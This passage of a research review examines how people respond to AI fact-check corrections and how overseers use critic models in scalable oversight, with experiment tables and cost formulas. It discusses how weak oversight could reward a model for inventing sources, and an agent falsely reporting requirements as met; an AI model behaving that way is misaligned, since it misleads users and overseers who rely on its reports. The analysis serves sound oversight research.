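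| Edit the answer in place | The correction is where the error was | Readers may overlook the change, and copies stay wrong |
| Highlight doubtful passages | Readers can see which claim is in doubt | Readers have to find out whether the doubt is justified |
| Add a side panel or new message | There is room for reasons and sources | Readers have to open it and connect it with the claim |
| Let users ask for a check | It interrupts nobody | People without doubts don't ask |

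In most experiments on these designs, people saw the check and the answer together. The results can show whether people notice, believe and act on such a check, but not whether a late check would work as well.

### Hiding or changing doubtful text

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared hiding errors with pointing them out. They asked 148 employees of their own company to imagine they were journalists using AI-written biographies. Each participant read four biographies of little-known people, averaging about 150 words. Human annotators had labelled 43% of the claims in them as wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was true and could open a Wikipedia article to check.

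| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful facts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Reliable facts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful facts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful facts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People judged significantly better when the doubtful facts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted. But neither omitting the facts nor making them vague led to significantly better judgments than showing the original answer. Hiding the facts did raise trust significantly compared with the original answer, but not people's stated wish to use the system.

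The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the highlights came from the human labels. Someone who rejected every statement that matched a highlighted passage and accepted the rest would have been right almost every time. Many participants must have misunderstood the highlights, distrusted them or forgotten them by the time they answered. Participants who saw highlights also opened Wikipedia least often, although the difference wasn't significant, perhaps because the highlights seemed to make checking unnecessary.

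An automated checker would also remove some true facts. The biographies contained about 19 true facts each, so a checker that wrongly flagged 10% of them would remove about two per biography. Removing a wrong date doesn't supply the right one, which a journalist would still need.

Participants never saw the text that the researchers removed, so the experiment tests filtering an answer before people read it, not editing it afterwards. If an assistant silently changes 6.4% to 4.6%, an analyst who looks back may think they misread the figure, and one who doesn't look back won't know it changed. In the memory experiments, corrections lasted longest when they showed both claims, which suggests that a visible edit, with 6.4% struck out beside 4.6%, would work better. Neither kind of edit would change the figure already copied into the analyst's report, and there seems to be no published test of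 either with AI answers.

Holding back an answer also gives the user time to look at the evidence. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for food scientists that shows the evidence it has retrieved before its answer. In a preliminary study, five students used an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. Some stuck to the answer they had read, and some trusted the tables too much. Six people with experience in food science then tried the new system. They inspected evidence before seeing the answer and traced some discrepancies back to their source. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they caught more errors than they otherwise would have. They also couldn't spot a missing fact that neither they nor the system knew.

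### Highlighting passages

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how highlighting affects people's use of both good and bad advice. About 400 US adults answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o in one of four forms and answered again. The table covers LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

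| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a general disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With an argument but no stated answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. It may also have made them reject more right advice, though that change wasn't significant. In the experiment, half of the LSAT advice was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If only 5% had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, highlighting would have reduced the share of good decisions by about 12 percentage points. A better checker might avoid much of this loss by highlighting less in right answers.

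The highlights in this experiment marked words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability (below about 61% for pink and below about 37% for red), not words that had failed a fact check. A word may get a low probability because another would fit equally well, and an outdated figure may get a high one. Participants also took longer over highlighted advice than plain advice, and rated it as less accurate and less helpful.

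People may like highlights when they can see that they are useful. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw an answer beside a reliable source text and rated several ways of marking the answer's errors. They most liked having every phrase coloured on a scale from red for inaccurate to green for accurate. This raised trust in the system, measured out of seven, from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second.

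In the first experiment, about half of the answer was wrong, and the wording was identical with and without colours. People therefore trusted the system more with colours even though the errors were the same. That may be reasonable if they were crediting it for flagging them. But participants found the coloured answer significantly easier to validate only in the first experiment, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone found more errors. Their results are evidence about what people like. Do and Geyer's experiment suggests that a highlight can be accurate without improving judgement.

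With longer answers, users must also decide where to start checking. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to check two long AI answers, with at most five checks for each. For one answer, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high confidence. For the other, the U-Lens system highlighted specific doubtful points, ranked them in a list beside the text, and explained what might be wrong with each and how to check it.

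With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. On average, they spent 0.13 of their five checks on points without errors, compared with 1.75 when they had only the labels. They correctly judged 72.5% of the points they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the difference wasn't significant. The system clearly helped them choose what to check, but the study had too few participants to show whether it also helped them reach the right verdict.

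### What readers infer from unmarked text

If a product marks only some passages, readers may assume that someone has verified the rest. One of Mei and colleagues' participants said that if an error appeared in a sentence U-Lens hadn't marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully, but a third spent extra time searching it for problems the system had missed.

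These are remarks from interviews. The study didn't measure whether people missed more errors in unmarked text than they would have in an answer with no marks at all, so this side effect is plausible but not established for AI answers.

The harm would depend on how many errors the checker misses. Suppose a careful reader finds 30% of errors without help. A checker then flags half of the errors, and the reader acts on half of the valid flags. If the reader stops checking everything else, they will fix only 25% of the errors, fewer than they found alone. If the checker flagged 90% of errors, the same reader would fix 45%. Partial marking is riskiest when the checker misses many errors or, like Gemini's former double-check feature, leaves statements unmarked if it can't assess them.

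If every phrase were coloured, and text the checker hadn't assessed had its own colour, readers could tell that text from verified text. But they might then trust green text too much. *HoT* (2025) studies answers that highlight the facts they rely on, and warns that these highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, the researchers had a second model rate how confident it was in each highlight. It gave its top rating to 79.2% of highlights in right answers, but also to 73.0% of those in wrong answers.

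A reader would therefore learn almost nothing from a top rating. If right and wrong answers were equally common and had equal numbers of highlights, 48% of the top-rated highlights would be in wrong answers. The lowest rating was more informative, because it went to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in right ones. Under the same assumptions, about 70% of the lowest-rated highlights would be in wrong answers. With a checker like this, it might be better for a developer to show only the low ratings and state that the remaining text is unverified.

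### Sources and explanations

Links and reasons can have opposite effects on reliance, and a side panel has room for both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from an AI system called Theta and then submitted their own answer.

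| What Theta's response contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with many of the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a good check should do. But when a response included both sources and an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers nearly as often as when they saw only the answer.

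Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources but no explanation, they opened one 28% of the time, and agreement with Theta was 10 percentage points lower than without sources. If that drop came only from people who opened a source, a little over a third of them changed their minds. The real share may be higher, because some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, which could have raised agreement among those who didn't open them. Participants who saw sources were more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

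The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment measured the effect of good links. Users would be just as reluctant to click on a separate correction in a side panel. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of explanations for answers based on retrieved documents, also reports that some participants overlooked or dismissed explanations when they felt they already understood the topic.

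People noticed some errors without opening anything. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put over two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent. The researchers hadn't planned these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests putting conflicting evidence next to the claim. For example, showing "The statistics office gives 4.6%" beside the analyst's 6.4% would expose the conflict without a click.

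Explanations can help people catch errors if they contain something the reader can test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, four of which were wrong. They counted an error as recovered if the participant chose the right answer instead of the AI's. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered 27.5% of its errors. The rate was 35% when they also saw the AI's probability for each option, 36.2% with an explanation by a human expert, and 47.5% with the AI's own explanation.

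The AI's explanations also increased agreement with its right answers, from 62.5% to 89.2%. People who saw them answered 72.5% of questions correctly, more than the AI's 60%, but still recovered fewer than half of its errors. With 20 people in each group, the recovery rates of 47.5% and 27.5% correspond to 38 and 22 errors out of 80. The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake, so the evidence for a difference in recovery is less secure than the evidence for a difference in accuracy.

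The order was different on visual puzzles, where people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw its explanations and 37.5% when they saw its probabilities. The differences between the forms of support weren't significant, though (p = .055). In another puzzle study, with 27 people, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy.

A careful reader can find the flaw in a bad explanation of an LSAT answer because the question contains everything needed to test the argument. Kim and colleagues' factual questions lacked that information, as does the analyst's question. An explanation of why unemployment stands at 6.4% could be logical and still rest on an old figure. For factual errors, a link to the current figure is probably more useful than more reasoning.

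### Checks that users request

People rarely seem to start a check just because a button is available. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) describes 16 academics who used AI assistants for half an hour on research tasks they had already planned. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about verification. Two participants used Gemini, and neither used its double-check function.

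Two people are too few to show how often Gemini's users ignored the button, but the other participants' behaviour helps explain why users might ignore it. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Six noticed inaccuracies but accepted them without investigating, in some cases because the error didn't matter for the task. One checked a quotation, found it genuine, and then didn't check the next two.

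Waiting until someone needs the information saves effort on answers that nobody uses. But people are then most likely to welcome a check when they are about to put an answer into a document, and the chat window may be closed by that time. Requested checks also miss errors that users don't suspect, which limits the benefit that Lu and colleagues found when people asked for second opinions.

### General disclaimers

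General disclaimers are easy to show to every user. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a reminder to verify the advice was the only measure that significantly improved how well people told good advice from bad on the LSAT questions. Those who saw it were 1.62 times as likely to switch to right advice as to wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for plain advice. The reminder did not significantly improve this ability when people estimated beans and sweets. Each participant answered only four questions, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

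The standard notice under ChatGPT's answers has done less well. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 fourth-year medical students diagnosed three cases, then read an argument for the other possible diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Some also saw a prominent version of the notice. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the notice didn't change how much students followed the advice. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the notice prevents errors. The same notice had no significant effect in Spearing and colleagues' experiment on an article about tax cuts.

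More specific warnings look more promising. The same review cites work in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people verify errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. With a note that the assistant often gives outdated economic statistics, the analyst would at least know which figures to look up.

### Whether to hold the answer or correct it later

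Holding answers prevents some errors that late corrections wouldn't, but it makes everyone wait, including the people whose answers were right. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, s the checker's hit rate, u the uptake of late corrections, L the loss from each uncorrected error, and c the cost of making one user wait. Ignoring false alarms, holding is worthwhile when:

p × s × (1 − u) × L > c

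With p = 0.05 and s = 0.9, as in the earlier example, the checker catches 45 errors in 1,000 answers. If uptake is 25%, users act on about 11 of the late corrections, and holding the answers would have prevented the other 34 errors. At $100 each, those errors cost about $3,400, or $3.40 an answer, so holding saves money if waiting costs less than that. The table shows how this limit changes with uptake and the loss from an error.

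| Uptake of late corrections | Error costs $1 | Error costs $100 | Error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 cents | $3.38 | $33.75 |
| 50% | 2 cents | $2.25 | $22.50 |
| 75% | 1 cent | $1.13 | $11.25 |

Raising uptake from 25% to 75% cuts the limit by two thirds, but an error in a business report can cause a thousand times the loss of an error in the answer to an idle question. The purpose of the answer will therefore usually matter more to the decision than how well late corrections work.

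If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, a 21-second wait for a 300-word answer and a five-second check costs about 18 cents. With 25% uptake, holding the answer until the check finishes would then be worthwhile if an error costs more than about $5. With a two-minute check, the wait would be 136 seconds and cost $1.13, so an error would have to cost more than about $34. These estimates assume that every second is equally annoying, but users who tolerate a 20-second wait might leave during a two-minute one.

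False alarms can favour either holding answers back or correcting them later. If the checker wrongly flags a held answer, the assistant may replace a right answer before anyone has seen it. The same false alarm sent later harms only the users who accept it, and they can still compare the two answers, which favours correcting later. But many late false alarms could cause alarm fatigue. Users would then accept fewer corrections, which would strengthen the case for holding answers.

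A developer could also run a quick check on every answer and hold only the doubtful ones for a slower check. The quick checker in the example flags 140 of 1,000 answers, 95 of them wrongly. If the slower check judged all 140 correctly, it would remove the false alarms and prevent the same $3,375 of losses with 140 long waits instead of 1,000. The prevented losses would then cover a cost of up to about $24 per long wait, minus a share of the cost of the short wait that the quick check imposes on everyone.

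Quick checks of this kind already exist. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on that uses a language model's internal activity to score each passage for uncertainty. It adds less than 3% to the running time, or about half a second for an answer that takes 16 seconds to write. However, the researchers trained it to predict how often a claim would lack support if the model answered the same question many times. It therefore detects claims on which the model is inconsistent, and a model that gave the same outdated unemployment rate every time would appear certain.

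## What this means for people who supervise and train AI systems

Overseers are people whose judgements developers use to approve an AI system's work or to train the system. An overseer who disregards a valid correction can do more damage than an analyst who leaves one report wrong by doing the same, because a model may learn to repeat the error.

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that help people judge AI work too difficult or too plentiful for them to judge unaided. In one design, a model answers a question, a second model (the critic) writes a criticism of the answer, and an overseer reads both and approves or rejects the answer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that overseers would approve. This step is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train assistants.

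The criticism comes after the answer, so it is a correction. Overseers have some advantages over the analyst because they usually see the criticism beside the answer, reading it is their job, and they haven't yet based any work on the answer. But they still have to believe the criticism and act on it.

### The errors that overseers approve

Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers in which the critic finds the error, and u the uptake, here the share of valid criticisms that lead the overseer to reject the answer. Overseers then reject d × u of the wrong answers and approve the rest:

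Share of all answers that are wrong but approved = e × (1 − d × u)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong (e = 0.2) and the critic finds the error in 160 of them (d = 0.8). If overseers act on half of the valid criticisms, they reject 80 wrong answers and approve the other 120, which is 12% of all answers. If they act on 90%, they approve only 56 wrong answers (5.6%). Making the critic perfect would help less, because overseers who still acted on only half of its criticisms would approve 100 wrong answers.

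The formula assumes that overseers find no errors by themselves, and it leaves out mistaken criticisms. If the critic criticizes a share f of correct answers, and overseers accept a share a of those criticisms, they wrongly reject (1 − e) × f × a of all answers. The table shows both kinds of mistake per 1,000 answers.

| Criticisms that overseers accept | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected if the critic faults 10% of them | Right answers rejected if the critic faults 30% of them |
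|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 90% of all | 56 | 72 | 216 |
| 90% of valid ones, 50% of mistaken ones | 56 | 40 | 120 |

With the critic that faults 10% of right answers, accepting 90% of criticisms instead of half reduces total mistakes from 160 to 128. With the critic that faults 30%, it raises the total from 240 to 272. The break-even point in this example is a critic that faults 20% of right answers.

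Approved errors matter in training because the model is rewarded for approval. If an approved answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a wrong answer earns 1 − d × u on average, where d is the share of errors the critic finds and u is the share of those criticisms that overseers act on. If the critic finds 95% of arithmetic slips and overseers act on 90% of those criticisms, a slip earns about 0.15. If the critic finds only 40% of invented sources and overseers act on half of those criticisms, an invented source earns 0.8. Admitting that it has no source might earn the model less than that if overseers find the admission unhelpful, and training would then teach the model to invent sources.

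Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that careless approval could reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves any fluent explanation, the developer treats the approval as success, and training produces confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage more careless approval. The argument is plausible, but they don't report a measured case.

### What criticism does for overseers

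Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested the idea with summaries of stories and articles. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they report that people who could read a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws. When a summary was deliberately misleading, these people also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

People in the assisted group took about as many flaws from the model's criticisms as unaided people found in total. They found about half that many themselves, which was about a third of the flaws they reported. The model may have pointed out flaws they would have found anyway, but they may also have searched less.

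OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often left them unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, so at least some of the deletions were sensible.

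McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic found fault with an answer, they asked people to review it again with the criticism in view, and 24% of these reviews lowered the rating substantially. Without criticisms, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap may be because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out. The 24% doesn't measure uptake either, because nobody established how many of the criticisms were valid. The researchers didn't train a model on the revised ratings, so they could only assume that better reviews would produce a better model.

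*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on "amplified oversight", tested whether overseers can tell good criticism from bad. The researchers asked people to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, with varying amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The main results concern the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

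When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people judged 71.3% of sentences correctly without help, 79.3% when they saw its evidence (the search results and the quotations it had selected), and 86% when they also saw its reasoning and verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided people, while those who saw only the evidence did about as well as unaided people (64.0% compared with 61.5%). The full output therefore made people accept more criticisms, both right and wrong, as in the second row of the table above. Showing only the evidence came closer to the third row.

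The benefit didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, the raters' unaided accuracy on the whole set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. Showing them the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the full output with a confidence score reduced their accuracy. A developer who tests a critic with new overseers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

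### Criticism before or after a verdict

An overseer who has already given a verdict has to reverse it to act on a criticism. The closest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also asked people for a verdict first. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar topic, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one of the statements, and then chose again.

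Among people who judged the debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). People can therefore revise a choice they have committed to, at least after reading both sides. However, the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which left a lot of room for improvement. Based on the percentages, only about 92 people judged the debates, too few to show that their final accuracy was better than the 50% expected from guessing.

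Nobody in that experiment read the debate before choosing. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to testing early criticism. Its 192 participants guessed the answers to questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, then discussed them with a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was right most of the time, and its own answers were right on three questions in four. Before the discussion, half the participants read arguments the chatbot had written for both possible answers.

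The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong. But the other participants never saw the prepared arguments, so the benefit may have come from the arguments' content rather than their timing.

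A large trial in scientific publishing shows that people can use criticism that arrives late. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the trial, in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews of research papers at the ICLR 2025 conference after reviewers had submitted them. Until the review period ended, reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) reports that the feedback led reviewers to revise real reviews. However, the feedback was meant to make reviews more informative, and rewording a review is easier than reversing its verdict.

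None of these studies gave the same criticism to some overseers before their verdict and to others afterwards. We therefore don't know how much reaching a verdict first reduces overseers' use of the criticism.

### Reviewing work that an agent has finished

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and people often review the work only at the end. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such reviews, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code.

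In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, six of them because the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

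In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record and compared this design with the standard display. Each participant judged eight outputs, half of which were wrong.

| | Standard display | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

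The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The reported figures also imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, so the new design didn't help them catch more errors. It did make them more confident when they missed one. These effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it.

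One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. A critic that examined the work independently could have contradicted the agent. But independent checking can also raise confidence in errors. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online.

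Software companies have larger-scale evidence. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer to comment on proposed changes to its programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that code authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These rates only approximate uptake because they include mistaken comments. If 80% of comments were valid and code authors acted only on those, a rate of 52.7% would mean an uptake of 66%.

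OpenAI let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. For automatic checks during training, it accepts more false alarms to miss fewer errors. No overseer is there to grow tired or distrustful of these checks, but every false alarm penalises a correct answer.

Developers at other companies also leave many AI comments unanswered. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 45% of developers said that code authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short or mostly code, perhaps because the code author could paste in the fix. Users might likewise act on a critic's comments more often if it supplied a corrected answer, but that would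 also make mistaken criticism easier to accept.

These reviewers resemble the design described at the start of this section, but they advise the person who wrote or requested the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Four remedies and the evidence for them

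| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show the criticism before the overseer decides | No direct comparison with showing it afterwards | Overseers may share the critic's mistakes |
| Combine independent judgements | More accurate in several sets of data | Needs more people |
| Pause before irreversible steps | Already in products, but its effect on uptake is untested | Frequent pauses cause approval fatigue |
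| Plant known errors | Researchers have used it to test critics and users of coding agents | Planted errors may differ from natural ones |

Overseers who see the criticism early don't anchor on a verdict of their own and then have to reverse it. Holding an answer until the criticism is ready also does little harm in training, because no user is waiting for it. The rule for whether to hold an answer or correct it later will therefore nearly always lead to holding it.

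Showing overseers a criticism alongside the answer can make their judgments less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if a shared critique is wrong, everyone who reads it may make the same mistake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation. An overseer could do this and then see the answer and the criticism together, though nobody seems to have tested that sequence.

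Combining independent judgements is the approach with the best evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either judgement. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice. The table shows how often each method reached the right decision after a disagreement.

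| Who settles the disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| An independent second person | 71% | 47% |

People mostly kept their own answer whether the AI was right or wrong. A second person has no earlier answer to defend, but tends to make the same mistakes as the AI. The procedure therefore gains 37 points when the AI is right and loses 33 when it is wrong, so it helps only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In these data, the AI was right in about 62%. If the same gains and losses applied to the earlier checker, whose corrections were valid only 32% of the time, the procedure would make decisions worse. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

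Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and needed people for only the other 280 of 1,918 sentences, which they decided by a majority vote of human raters. The fact-checker alone was 87.7% accurate. Accuracy was 89.3% with the votes of unaided raters and 91.3% when the raters saw the fact-checker's evidence. In Carro and colleagues' data, combining judges' votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy further.

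Pausing before irreversible steps lets a criticism arrive in time. Magentic-UI, for example, asks for approval before actions such as a payment. But the three Microsoft studies didn't test whether these pauses prevent errors, and in Anthropic's coding study most testers approved a dangerous command when the agent paused to ask. A pause is probably most useful when a critic has found a specific problem to show the user at that moment. In training, the corresponding step is the training run. Until it starts, a developer can easily withdraw an approval, so even a criticism that arrives weeks after the overseer's verdict can keep the run from rewarding an error.

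Planted errors can measure uptake, though they don't raise it directly. A developer could mix 100 wrong answers, each with a valid criticism, into overseers' ordinary work and count how many they reject. If they reject 70, uptake is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. With e = 0.2 and d = 0.8, wrong answers that overseers approve would then make up between 7.4% and 10.2% of all answers.

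The audit should also include right answers with mistaken criticisms, because an overseer who rejects every answer the critic faults would otherwise get a perfect score. Wrong answers without any criticism would show whether overseers still look for errors the critic missed. The developer would have to remove all the planted answers before training.

Mitchell and colleagues propose such audits for people who supervise agents, with a break, a change of task or retraining for those who miss planted errors. They haven't tested this, and they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. The choice of planted errors also affects the result. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted were more severe and harder for people to catch than the bugs raters had found in ordinary work. Uptake measured with bugs like these might not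 match uptake for the errors that overseers usually meet.
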